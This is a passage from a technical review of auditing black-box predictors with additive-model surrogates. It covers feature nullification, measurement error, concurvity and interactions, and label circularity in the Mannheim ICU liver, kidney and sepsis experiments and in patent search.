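With both features in the model, least squares chooses the slopes *b*₁ and *b*₂ so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with each feature. That gives two equations, with the covariances between features on the left and those between feature and label on the right:

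*b*₁ + 0.7*b*₂ = 1

0.7*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 0.7

The only solution is *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0, with *R*² = 1. The slope of *x*₂ drops from 0.7 to 0 because *x*₂ predicted the label only through its correlation with *x*₁.

A merely powerful predictor usually has a weaker effect on the features correlated with it. Suppose a feature *x*₃ also has a correlation of 0.7 with *x*₁ but shares nothing else with *x*₂, so that *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of 0.49. In a model with *x*₂ and *x*₃ but without *x*₁, each gets a slope of 0.47, and *R*² is 0.66. Each slope is smaller than it would be without the other feature, but neither feature is redundant, because they are separate noisy measures of *x*₁ and predict better together than either does alone. Both slopes fall to 0 only when *x*₁ is added to the model.

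A powerful feature can nullify another without helping to define the label, so Hagmann and colleagues go too far when they write that powerful features will not cause nullification. If *x*₃ were a noisy copy of *x*₂, it would hold no information about *x*₁ that *x*₂ lacks, and *x*₂ would flatten its curve completely even though *x*₂ plays no part in defining the label. Something similar happened in one of the patent experiments. Riezler and Hagmann trained a neural network on the two text scores plus inventor and examiner citations, but withheld the patent-family indicator, which also helps to define the label. In the surrogate for this network, the curve for the neural text score still went flat, while the tf-idf curve weakened but did not. When the network had only inventor citations alongside the text scores, both scores kept a strong contribution.

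The evidence is therefore a *D*² near 1 together with the flattening of every other feature's curve. One flat curve alone proves little. For example, when *x*₂ flattens the curve of its own noisy copy, *R*² stays at 0.49, so something else must determine the label.

The two steps also overlap more than the procedure suggests. If the selected features fit the outputs perfectly, the larger GAM can also fit them perfectly with all the added curves at zero. Apart from small effects of the smoothing penalty, the added curves can then be non-zero only if some combination of curves cancels out across the records, which means that the features can substitute for one another. Step 2 therefore mainly tests for substitutes after a perfect fit, but after a 95% fit, as for the kidney score, it also tests whether the other features can explain any of the missing 5%.

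### The proposition and its proof

Hagmann and colleagues state the general result as a proposition about a rule *l* that computes *y* from the features *x*₁ to *x*ᵤ, where the dataset also contains features that the rule does not use. If a GAM can approximate *l*, then as the number of records grows, the fitted curve of every feature in the rule converges to a nonzero curve, and the fitted curve of every other feature converges to zero. In an audit, *l* is the function the black box computes.

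The proof rests on two properties. An estimator is consistent if its error becomes arbitrarily small, with a probability that approaches 1, as records accumulate. In symbols, for every margin *ε* > 0,

*P*(|*θ*ₙ − *θ*₀| > *ε*) → 0 as *n* → ∞

where *θ*₀ stands for the parameters that generated the data (here, the true curves) and *θ*ₙ for the estimate from *n* records. A model is identifiable if different parameters always imply different distributions of the outputs. Without that, two sets of curves could explain the same data equally well and no amount of data would decide between them.

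The argument then takes four steps.

1. Since *l* is a sum of curves, some set of parameters *θ*₀ in the GAM family describes it. The rule does not depend on the unused features, so their curves in *θ*₀ are zero.
2. By identifiability, no other set of parameters describes the same data.
3. By consistency, the fitted curves converge to those in *θ*₀.
4. The fitted curves of the unused features therefore converge to zero, and those of the features in the rule do not.

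In the Gaussian example, *θ*₀ is the pair of slopes (1, 0), and it is the unique solution unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1.

The guarantee applies only in the limit, as the number of records grows indefinitely, so it doesn't establish how flat a curve should be after 5,000 records. It also covers only GAMs built from splines. Hagmann and colleagues point out that nobody has shown consistency for neural additive models, in which a small neural network produces each curve, or for other variants without splines. The theorem therefore doesn't cover curves made from decision trees, which an auditor might prefer for their sharper steps.

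The proof also has a gap. The proposition requires only that a GAM can approximate the rule, but consistency as defined requires the true model to be in the family. When the rule is not exactly a sum of curves, the fit converges to the best additive approximation, in which an unused feature can have a curve well away from zero. This can matter a great deal for rules with interactions, but it hardly matters for a rule like the liver score, because a flexible curve can approximate four steps very closely.

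### When the auditor's copy of the feature is inexact

The auditor may not have the exact value that the black box received. The hospital's export may round it, or give a daily average where the black box read the latest result. (An error in the measurement itself does no harm if the black box and the auditor both have the same wrong value, because the output is then still a function of what the auditor sees.)

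Suppose the auditor's column is *x*₁ plus independent error with variance 0.1. The variance of the column is now 1.1, and nothing else in the equations changes:

1.1*b*₁ + 0.7*b*₂ = 1

0.7*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 0.7

The solution is *b*₁ = 0.836 and *b*₂ = 0.115, with an *R*² of 0.916. Nullification is only partial. Because the recorded *x*₁ is slightly unreliable, *x*₂ again has something to add about the true value. The effect grows with the error:

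| Error variance | *R*², recorded *x*₁ alone | Slope of recorded *x*₁ | Slope of *x*₂ | *R*², both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.013 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.836 | 0.115 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.338 | 0.464 | 0.662 |

These are the values in an infinitely large sample, so the leftover slope will remain however many records the auditor collects. More records will only make the auditor more certain that the slope is not zero.

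Social scientists know this problem well, because they often want to show that one variable matters after controlling for another. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02, close to the correct value of zero, after controlling for the recorded temperature. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. These ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature. Controlling for them reduced the correlation only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the standard test wrongly found that ice-cream sales predicted deaths independently of temperature 92% of the time.

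Better measurement helps, but less than one might hope. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of 0.8, correlations of only 0.2 and 30,000 records, the test wrongly finds a contribution in 25% of cases, compared with 5% for a sound test. Clinical audit data can easily include that many records.

Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, derive the size of the leftover link when only the control variable contains error. Let *R* be its reliability, and let its true value have a correlation of *β* with the outcome and *γ* with the other feature. Their result simplifies to a partial correlation (the correlation that remains after removing what the control explains) of

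*βγ*(1 − *R*) / √((1 − *Rβ*²)(1 − *Rγ*²))

The link falls steadily to zero as *R* rises to 1. Westfall and Yarkoni found that a moderately reliable control could be worse than a very unreliable one, which would have made it harder for an auditor to decide whether to pay for better data. Zoh and colleagues trace that finding to the assumption that both variables are equally unreliable. In this example, *R* is 1/1.1, or 0.91, *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.7, so the formula gives a link of 0.28, which is noticeable for such a small error.

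The best remedy is to get the exact column that the black box used. If that isn't possible, an auditor who knows the error variance, say from repeated measurements, can subtract it from the 1.1 in the first equation and recover slopes of 1 and 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make this kind of correction for several variables at once. All such corrections depend on assumptions about the error that an outside auditor often can't easily check.

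### Copies and concurvity

Now let *x*₂ be an exact copy of *x*₁. Both equations become *b*₁ + *b*₂ = 1, and any split of the weight fits perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). The slopes are no longer identifiable, so the second step of the proof fails. The auditor's result now depends on the software. A penalty on squared slopes selects (0.5, 0.5), because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares, and then neither feature goes flat. A program that drops redundant columns will flatten one of the two for reasons unrelated to the black box.

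Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, using neural additive models and the same rule, *y* = *x*₁. They trained each version from 40 random starting points. When the data contained an exact copy of *x*₁, the models used both features. The researchers then added a penalty on correlations between the curves, which pushed each model to use one feature, either *x*₁ or its copy. When the second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁ instead of being a copy, the penalised models were more likely to use *x*₁.

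This can happen even when the features are uncorrelated. In another of their experiments, *x*₁ is a Gaussian variable *z*, *x*₂ is its absolute value |*z*|, and the label equals *x*₂. The correlation between the two features is zero, yet a V-shaped curve for *x*₁ reproduces *x*₂ exactly. A hospital table that lists both a patient's signed temperature deviation and the size of that deviation has this structure. Either feature alone gives a perfect fit, and the search would select *x*₂ because a straight line uses fewer effective degrees of freedom than a V. That choice happens to be right here, but it comes from the shapes of the curves, and a black box that takes *z* as input and computes the absolute value internally would produce the same table.

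Concurvity is the general term for when curves of some features can approximate a curve of another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) explain in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that if a curve *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) approximately equals a sum of curves *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) of other features, then for any number Δ, adding Δ*h*ᵢ to the curve of *x*ᵢ and subtracting Δ*h*ⱼ from the curve of each *x*ⱼ leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

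They illustrate this with artificial data on seven features, three of which directly affect the target. One of those three, *x*₅, is the square of *x*₃ plus a little noise. Neural additive models with the three correct features had a typical test error of 0.528. The error was 0.539 with *x*₃ in place of *x*₅, and 0.521 with all seven features. These differences are too small to show which set is right. An auditor should find the sets easier to tell apart, because most of the error here comes from random noise in the target, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a black box normally adds no noise to its outputs.

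Concurvity and measurement error are much worse together than apart. If the correlation in the Gaussian example rises to 0.99 and the error variance stays at 0.1, the slope is only 0.17 for the recorded *x*₁ and 0.83 for *x*₂. So *x*₂, which the rule ignores, has nearly flattened *x*₁, which the rule uses. The search also goes wrong, because *x*₂ alone has an *R*² of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the recorded *x*₁.

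The R package mgcv, which fits spline-based GAMs, has a function that can help detect this danger, documented in *GAM concurvity measures*. It splits each curve into a part that other curves in the model can reproduce and a remainder, then reports the squared size of the reproducible part as a share of the whole curve's squared size. According to the R Project source, 0 means no problem and 1 means that the curve is not identifiable at all. For straight lines in the original Gaussian example, the share is 0.7² = 0.49. The function can compare a curve with all the others together or with one at a time. One of its three versions uses the worst curve that the feature could have, which is fairly pessimistic, according to RDocumentation.

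A high concurvity value shows that two features are interchangeable in these records, but not which one the black box uses. Miller, in *vis_concurvity*, the manual page for a plotting tool, suggests removing one of them and repeating the selection to see whether the result is stable. For an audit, it makes sense to try removing each in turn. If either feature alone flattens the effects of all the others, the audit can conclude only that the black box uses one of the two.

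### Rules that are not sums

The remaining assumption is that the rule is additive. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let *y* be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit on the untransformed scale is −0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* | Additive prediction | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
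| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

*R*² is 0.667. The error that remains is not random. It is positive whenever the coins agree and negative whenever they differ.

Suppose the surrogate also has a feature *x*₃ that indicates, with 90% reliability, whether the coins are equal. The average leftover error is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.2 when *x*₃ is 1 and −0.2 when it is 0. The surrogate therefore gives *x*₃ a weight of 0.4, and *R*² rises to 0.88. The curve for *x*₃ is clear and stable, even though the rule does not use *x*₃ and the model includes both defining features without measurement error.

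Adding the product *x*₁*x*₂ to the surrogate fixes this. The product equals the label, so the weight of *x*₃ returns to 0 and *R*² to 1. The version of the proposition in Riezler and Hagmann's textbook accordingly uses a GAM that may include pairwise terms.

An auditor who adds pairwise terms needs a way to choose the few pairs to include. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called FAST, which first fits the single-feature curves and then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error. They also warn that interaction terms can absorb effects that belong to single features, unless the software constrains the terms to be separate. In the coin example, adding the raw product to the model reduces the separate weights of *x*₁ and *x*₂ from 0.5 to 0, so an auditor who looked only at the single-feature curves would think that the surrogate uses neither. A rule that combines three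 features can also leave the same kind of patterned error after all pairs are included.

A log-odds link is a simpler solution here, as it was for the alarm that requires both infection and organ failure. A GAM with that link does not need *x*₃.

### Deciding whether a curve is flat

Riezler and Hagmann judge flatness by eye, and report that the nullified curves still look like constant zero lines when they enlarge the plots. That is enough in clear cases, but in others whether a curve looks flat can depend on the scale of the axis. In the example with an error variance of 0.1, the curve with a slope of 0.115 would look flat on an axis scaled to fit the curve of *x*₁ and steep on an axis scaled to fit it alone.

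It is better to report the size of the curve. Zhang and colleagues mention two common measures, the curve's average absolute distance from its mean and its variance over the records. With either measure, an auditor can state how much of its contribution a feature has lost. In the example, *x*₂ has lost 84% of its slope.

Wood (2013) also describes a formal test in *On p-values for smooth components of an extended generalized additive model*. It uses a fitted curve's estimated uncertainty to calculate how probable a curve so far from zero would be if the true curve were zero. The test doesn't require refitting the model, but its result depends on the rank of the test statistic, which needs to be chosen carefully. Comparing models with and without the term can be worse, because the p-values are usually much too low for terms that the penalty can shrink away completely, such as random effects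 (Wood, *Mixed GAM Computation Vehicle with Automatic Smoothness Estimation*).

The test for whether a feature's curve is flat treats the gap between the surrogate and the black box's output as random noise. If the black box always returns the same output for the same input, the gap is actually the part of the function that the surrogate failed to fit. With enough records, the test will find a trace of this misfit in almost any correlated feature, especially if it counts repeated measurements from the same patients as independent. In a small dataset, a curve can pass as flat because there is too little data to detect its slope. An auditor can avoid both errors by deciding in advance how large a curve would still be negligible, then checking that the whole confidence band lies within that limit.

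The fitting method can also help nullify useless features. The usual penalty is zero for a straight line, so a useless feature may keep a slight slope by chance. Course slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, describe an extra penalty on each curve, which lets the fit shrink the whole curve to zero.

Refitting the surrogate on records resampled by patient shows whether the same features go flat each time. This reveals results that depend on a few patients. It often also reveals near-duplicate features, because which one goes flat changes between resamples. It does not guard against measurement error or a missing interaction, because these distort every resample in the same direction and produce a curve that is stable but wrong.

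### What follows if everything else goes flat

Nullification can tempt an auditor into three different conclusions:

- The black box's outputs can be reproduced from this feature.
- The black box computes its outputs with this feature.
- Someone made the training labels from this feature.

The surrogate directly supports only the claim that the outputs can be reproduced. To establish that claim, the auditor needs a *D*² near 1 on held-out patients, and preferably also on a group with a different mix of illnesses, because features that are correlated in one hospital may not be correlated in another.

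The claim that the black box itself uses the feature goes further, because even a very faithful surrogate may rely on other inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, should not have concluded that COMPAS relies on the features that were important in that model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) names race as a feature that was important in the surrogate but not necessarily in COMPAS. As in the two failures described above, race may have stood in for inputs that ProPublica lacked or had only in approximate form, or for nonlinear patterns in the score that a linear model cannot fit.

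The most direct extra evidence comes from an intervention, in which the auditor changes the feature, leaves every other input alone and watches the output. Riezler and Hagmann did a version of this with a network that used citations and text scores to predict whether a patent was relevant. On the test data, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patents that are relevant with the share of relevant patents that are flagged, was 100%. It fell to 0% when they set all the citation indicators to zero, which means the network no longer found any relevant patents. A duplicate or correlated column can't explain that result, because the other inputs did not change.

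The auditor cannot do this with a fixed set of records. The most valuable records are then those in which two nearly identical features disagree, such as those of patients whose bilirubin someone entered wrongly in one of two columns. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) proposes a more systematic approach, using causal discovery methods to separate features that may plausibly cause the output from those that only share a common cause with it. This approach yields only candidate causes, and only from the features the analyst chose beforehand.

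The claim about the training labels needs the most additional evidence, because other features are nullified whenever a black box uses few inputs, whatever its labels were. For example, a vendor might train a model to predict death with bilirubin as its only input. A surrogate that included bilirubin would fit the model's outputs perfectly and show flat effects for every other feature, even though nobody computed the deaths from bilirubin. From the nullification in their liver experiment, Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the network must have had the defining feature in its training data, but they had built the network and already knew what that data contained. An auditor of someone else's model cannot tell from the outputs alone whether bilirubin was only an input or also helped define the label.

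As a control, Riezler and Hagmann trained a second patent network without the citation indicators. Its F1 score was 75.9%. A surrogate for this network had the citations available, but the text scores still contributed strongly. Including a label-defining feature in the auditor's table is therefore not enough to produce nullification. However, the networks with and without the indicators both learned from labels defined by citations, so the control cannot show what would happen with labels from another source.

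In their lecture slides, Riezler and Hagmann assume an auditor who knows how the target is defined but has no access to the training data. Such an auditor can narrow the possibilities by comparing the surrogate's curve with the definition. If the curve for bilirubin has steps at the four thresholds of the liver score, the published rule is almost certainly involved, because nothing in the biology of the liver would put jumps at exactly those values. The rule may still not have come from training, since a programmer could have written it into the product by hand. Close agreement with a definition is weaker evidence when the curve lacks such steps. Epic's sepsis model, for example, agreed best with a definition that was not used in its training.

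To settle the matter, the auditor needs the vendor's account of how it made the labels, or a sample of them. With a sample, the auditor can run both steps directly on the labels, and the rule in the proposition is then the labelling rule. A feature that belongs to the rule can still show a flat effect if it hardly varies among the patients who meet the rule's other conditions, as one half of the sepsis definition did in the Mannheim data.

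## Detecting label-defining features in clinical data and in a neural network

Hagmann and colleagues first tested labels whose rules they knew, then neural networks they had trained themselves. The data come from the surgical intensive care unit of the University Medical Centre Mannheim in Germany. Riezler and Hagmann's textbook, which uses the same source, describes a 25-bed unit and adult patients whose complete stay fell between June 2016 and July 2017. The 2023 experiments use 43 measurements from 620 of these patients, with 323,404 measurement points for training and 80,671 for testing.

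*False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) had already presented the procedure as the "circularity test", with the liver score, the kidney score and patent search as examples. The 2023 paper added the full Sepsis-3 definition. Of the three clinical labels, this was the only one for which the procedure missed part of the rule.

### Liver, kidney and sepsis labels

For each label, Hagmann and colleagues compared a GAM that included the features the search selected with one that had only the remaining candidates.

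| Label | Features selected | *D*² without them | *D*² with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | creatinine, 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The liver score is the easiest case. Without bilirubin, the GAM used all four other candidates and still fitted poorly. With bilirubin, those four curves went flat. The bilirubin curve rose in steps at the thresholds of the published definition, so an analyst who had never seen the definition could have read it off the graph.

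For the kidney score, the curves for blood pH, urea, temperature and lactate were flat. Riezler and Hagmann found that the urine output curve follows the published steps of the scoring rule closely, while the creatinine curve follows them only roughly. Creatinine alone determines the score when it is high and urine output is normal, but few records show that combination because most patients with critically high creatinine also produced very little urine.

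The six candidate features for Sepsis-3 were the two parts of its definition, suspected infection and the highest SOFA score in the last 24 hours, plus white-cell count, cardiac output, sodium and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The search selected only infection. The SOFA score had a clear curve in the GAM without the infection feature, but the curve went flat when infection was added, even though the SOFA score is half of the definition.

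Hagmann and colleagues attribute this to the kind of patients on the ward. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below the threshold of 2. Infection alone therefore implies a positive label with a probability of 0.98, and the SOFA condition rarely changes the label. The 522 exceptions also account for the 2% missing from the fit. Predicting 0.98 for every infected observation leaves a total squared error of about 512. If the infections come from the full 404,075 measurement points, a constant prediction leaves about 25,700, or 50 times as much.

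This explains why the SOFA score had little to add, but not why the surrogate failed to use it for the 522 exceptions, which the score identifies perfectly. The likely reason is that the label requires both an infection and a SOFA score of 2 or more. If the surrogate adds its curves directly on the label's scale of 0 to 1, it has to apply the same SOFA curve to patients with and without an infection. Patients without an infection have a label of 0 whatever their score, and their records outnumber the infected ones by more than ten to one. If half of the records without an infection have a score of 2 or more, the best-fitting step at 2 is only 0.005 high. A pairwise term for infection and SOFA would recover the whole rule.

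The result also depends on which patients are in the ward. If only half of the infected observations had a SOFA score of 2 or more, infection alone would explain about 48% of the variance, and an auditor would know that something was missing. In Mannheim, the fit was so good that there seemed to be no reason to search further. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the selected features with any published definition of the label and checking whether the features that went flat vary enough in the records to have shown an effect.

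Hagmann and colleagues count all three cases as successes because the procedure exposed a label-defining feature each time. They add that most consensus definitions they know of combine measurements by a sum, a maximum or a logical "and". But exposing one such feature is easier than recovering the rule, and the procedure did not recover the "and". The sepsis experiment also supplied the infection flag and the SOFA score as ready-made features. A typical sepsis dataset contains the raw measurements behind the six organ scores, which are too many for a shortlist of five or six candidates.

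The sepsis result also implies, though the paper does not say so, that a model trained to reproduce Sepsis-3 labels in this unit would mostly learn when the doctors suspected an infection, because antibiotics and blood cultures define a suspected infection.

### Two neural networks for the liver score

For the black-box test, Hagmann and colleagues trained one neural network on all 43 features and another on all except bilirubin. They then used five shortlisted features to fit surrogates to each network's predictions on the test data.

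| Network | Accuracy on test labels | Surrogate *D*² with bilirubin | Surrogate *D*² without bilirubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with bilirubin | 97% | 99% | 40% |
| Trained without bilirubin | 76% | 39% | 34% |

The network trained with bilirubin scored 99.7% on its own training data, and Hagmann and colleagues find the small gap between this and the test result suspicious. The gap is weak evidence by itself, because a sound model can also show a small gap when the test data resemble the training data. The surrogate is far more informative, because bilirubin alone reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly, with a curve close to the published steps, while the other four curves flattened.

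For the network trained without bilirubin, no surrogate fitted well and no curve went flat. The curves looked similar whether or not the surrogate included bilirubin.

The five best-fitting surrogates for that second network all contain bilirubin, an input the network never received. Bilirubin must have stood in for inputs that were not on the shortlist, or for combinations of inputs that a sum of curves cannot express. A bilirubin curve in a surrogate is therefore no evidence that the black box uses bilirubin. An auditor whose table lacked a bilirubin column would be even worse off. The fit would be 40% for one network and 34% for the other, and the auditor would have little reason to suspect that the two work so differently.

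Hagmann and colleagues also intervened on the first network by setting bilirubin to 0 for every test record and leaving the other 42 inputs unchanged. The network then predicted a liver score of 0 for 99.7% of records, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share of true zeros in the test data. Roughly 19,000 test records have a higher score, but the network gave a non-zero prediction for only about 240 records in total, so it missed nearly every record of a failing liver.

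This confirms that the network depended almost exclusively on bilirubin, but it is not quite a test of missing data. The inputs were standardised, so the 0 given to the network represented an average bilirubin level, not a missing measurement. If that average lies below 1.2 mg/dl, the published rule would also return 0 for everyone. The result still matters in practice because missing values are commonly replaced with the average.

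### How much the contrast supports

The network trained without bilirubin is a weak control for the one that had learned the rule, because its accuracy of 76% is about what a model would get by predicting 0 for every patient. An accurate model that made its predictions without using the rule would have been a harder test.

The same figure makes it less clear that bilirubin stopped the first network from learning other signs of liver failure. When Hagmann and colleagues removed bilirubin during training, the resulting network showed no clear sign of having learned any. The other four candidates explain 26% of the deviance in the labels, so they carry some signal, but it may be too weak to move many predictions away from the most common score. Because the labels are so unbalanced, separate error rates for each score would have been more informative than accuracy.

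Riezler and Hagmann's textbook describes an earlier version of the experiment. They trained a seven-layer feedforward network on 45 measurements from the same patients, and it predicted the liver score with 98.1% accuracy. The surrogate with bilirubin again reached a *D*² of 99%. The surrogate without it reached 70%, compared with 40% in the later experiment, although the shortlist held the same five features. The fit with bilirubin therefore seems repeatable, but how much bilirubin improves it depends on details of the network or the fitting.

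They did the same for the kidney score. The network was 92.2% accurate, and its surrogates reached 93% with creatinine and urine output and 61% without them. (One sentence in the book's draft names urine output and bilirubin as the best pair, presumably by mistake, since the rest of the passage is about creatinine.) The curves for the three remaining features became flat here too.

These clinical experiments support only the conclusion that the procedure can find the features in a simple rule from a network's outputs when the network has reproduced that rule and the features are on the shortlist. All the evidence comes from 620 patients in one hospital, and the networks that Riezler and Hagmann describe share one basic design. A shortlist based on correlation may omit features that matter only in combination. All the clinical black boxes learned from labels made by a rule, and none predicted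 sepsis itself, so the experiments don't measure how often the procedure raises false alarms.

The Mannheim data would allow at least one such check, because the doctors there also recorded each day whether they thought each patient had sepsis. A researcher could train a network on those judgements, with all the usual measurements as inputs, and see whether the procedure wrongly singles out a defining feature.

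### Patent search and language models

The patent experiments are a better control, because the network trained on text similarity alone had learned something useful without the citations. When the network had all three citation indicators, the surrogate reached a *D*² of 100% if it was also given them and 69% if it was not.

This dataset also has many more independent cases than the hospital data. It contains 425,065 pairs, each matching one of 2,000 Japanese patents with an English document. Riezler and Hagmann used the pairs from 1,500 patents to train the network and those from the other 500 to test it. A pair counted as relevant if any of the three citation links existed, a simple rule that the network learned easily.

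The F1 score was 83% for a network given only inventor citations and nearly 100% for one given both inventor and examiner citations. A network can thus perform almost perfectly with only part of the label's definition. If the system is supposed to help examiners, examiner citations are a leak as well as a label-defining feature, because examiners have not yet chosen any citations when they start their search.

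The idea for the experiment came from a 2010 benchmark contest for patent search, in which Magdy and Jones extracted the applicant's citations from each new patent and added them to their results. They did this openly, so detecting it didn't require a surrogate. Riezler and Hagmann wanted to know whether an outsider could detect the same use of citations inside a neural network.

The second edition of Riezler and Hagmann's book, from 2024, adds an example with a language model, but the example does not look for label-defining features. It examines how far the measured performance of BART, fine-tuned to summarise news articles and online posts, depends on training settings and properties of the data. In the preface, they describe the circularity test as "in principle applicable" to any black box trained on non-public data, which is a claim about the method and not an experimental result.

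To apply the method to a language model, an auditor would first have to decide which properties of the text to measure, because a GAM needs a table of features and a language model receives text. In another experiment in the book, Riezler and Hagmann computed seven properties of sentence pairs, such as word overlap and the presence of a negation, and correlated them with the predictions of BERT, an earlier language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did not fit a GAM. Such a list of properties could easily omit the one that matters, and a surrogate built on it seems unlikely to fit almost perfectly unless the model's behaviour is very simple.

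### Disclosing the rule and separating labels from inputs

The easiest remedy is for dataset providers to disclose the rule behind their labels. Riezler and Hagmann ask providers and contest organisers to do this, and to warn participants against using the defining features as inputs. Some researchers already publish their criteria. For example, *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) gives a rule for sepsis that counts a bilirubin level that has doubled and is at least 2.0 mg/dl as one possible sign of organ failure. Anyone who uses such labels can check the model's inputs for defining features by comparing them with the rule, without needing a surrogate.

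Where the overlap is a problem, researchers can make the labels without using the inputs. The doctors' daily judgements in Mannheim, which they entered in an electronic questionnaire, come close to this. According to Riezler and Hagmann, these judgements agree with rule-made Sepsis-3 labels at a κ of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the doctors' judgements linked higher platelet counts to a greater risk of sepsis. This contradicts the SOFA score, which counts low platelets as a sign of organ failure, so a model that merely reconstructed the rule could not have found the link. Other sepsis research supports it.

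Riezler and Hagmann infer from the low κ that little circularity remains. This does not quite follow, because κ compares two sets of labels and does not measure how strongly either depends on the inputs. The doctors saw the same blood results as the model and knew the consensus definitions. Running the two-step procedure on their judgements would test for circularity more directly.

Expert labels also have practical drawbacks. Hospitals rarely record them, and the Mannheim judgements have a standard time of 2 p.m. each day, which is too coarse for a model meant to give a few hours' warning.

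### Forecasting the measurements

The other option is to keep every measurement as an input but change what the model predicts. Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*, trained models to forecast clinical variables over the next 24 hours, 131 in one public intensive-care database and 98 in another. They then applied the Sepsis-3 definition to the forecasts. Training uses no sepsis labels, so the model cannot learn to reconstruct them. A doctor can inspect the predicted bilirubin level, and a researcher can switch to another definition of sepsis without retraining the model.

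Staniek and colleagues claim that this leaves no room for circularity, shortcuts or leakage. That seems right for circularity, since they now apply the rule openly to predicted values. The claim is too strong for shortcuts, because some of their models receive a marker for each value that shows whether staff measured it or the researchers filled it in. A forecast can therefore still depend on doctors' decisions to order a test, much as the sepsis models described earlier could depend on a lactate order. Forecasting also doesn't correct errors in the definition itself, because the researchers still judge success by the Sepsis-3 label derived from the later measurements.

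The approach depends on accurate forecasts. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model to write out each step from the raw measurements to the organ scores and the final label. Their best version for sepsis combined this model with a dedicated forecasting model. This combined version applied the rules almost without error, and each part of the organ score followed from the forecasts it had made in at least 96% of cases. The forecasts were much less reliable. The fine-tuned model read the current creatinine level from the record correctly 99.8% of the time, but even the combined version forecast the next day's level to within 5% in only 45.5% of cases.

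Its F1 score for sepsis was 0.309. Because 7.3% of the cases were positive, a model that never predicted sepsis would be right 92.7% of the time but have an F1 score of 0. XGBoost, a standard program for boosted decision trees, learned the labels directly and scored between 0.300 and 0.332 on the same 24-hour task. These results suggest that forecasting first performs about as well as predicting the labels directly.

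The XGBoost result also bears on whether circularity carries over from diagnosis to prediction. Its AUROC was between 0.831 and 0.856, well below the near-perfect scores of the networks whose bilirubin input and liver label came from the same moment. A one-day gap evidently breaks much of the link between the inputs and the label. Part of the reason may be that the label required the SOFA score to rise by at least two points from one day to the next, so a patient whose values stayed the same did not qualify, however ill. With a shorter gap, or a label based on the level of the score instead of its change, the current day's measurements would reveal more about the label.

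Written-out steps make the prediction easier for a doctor to check, but they do not replace an audit. Staniek and colleagues caution that a correct chain of steps does not prove that the model computed its prediction that way.

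## Detecting features that are missing or wrongly recorded

The search for label-defining features can find only features in the auditor's table. If an important input is missing, the auditor may see only a poor fit, as in Mannheim without the bilirubin column. Tan and colleagues' *Distill-and-Compare* uses records of what later happened to the same people to find where a black box's scores differ from real outcomes, and to test whether the black box uses inputs that the auditor lacks.

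### Comparing the surrogate with an outcome model

The auditor fits a surrogate and an outcome model to the same records and features. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the outcome model's curve from the surrogate's to see where the black box assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support. Both models belong to the same class, so a limitation of that class will often distort both curves similarly, and the distortions will largely cancel out in the subtraction.

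The subtraction makes sense only if both curves are on the same scale. For a yes-or-no outcome, the outcome model works in log-odds, while the Chicago police score runs from 0 to 500. Tan and colleagues therefore plot each score against how often the outcome occurred. For COMPAS and the New York weapon formula, the log-odds of the outcome rise in nearly a straight line with the score. The Chicago plot is fairly flat up to 350 and then climbs steeply. This may be because the police stretched part of the scale to separate people at high risk, or because the audit data cover different people from the training data. For the Chicago and Lending Club scores, Tan and colleagues fit a curve that never falls, use it to convert the scores to log-odds, and train the surrogate on the converted scores.

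This step, calibration, assumes the original score was well calibrated. If the Chicago score overstated the risk of everyone above 400, the conversion would remove that error before the comparison began. The auditor could still see whether the black box attaches risk to the wrong features.

Chance can also separate the two curves. To measure this, Tan and colleagues refit both models on many random divisions of the data and record how much the curves vary. At each value of a feature, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

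average difference ± 1.96 √(Var(surrogate curve) + Var(outcome curve) − 2 Cov(surrogate curve, outcome curve))

The covariance term is included because both models train on the same samples, so an unusual sample can shift both curves together. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which makes false alarms less likely. But each interval covers only one value of the feature, so an auditor who checks 60 ages separately may still find a few apparent differences by chance.

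### Checks against known answers

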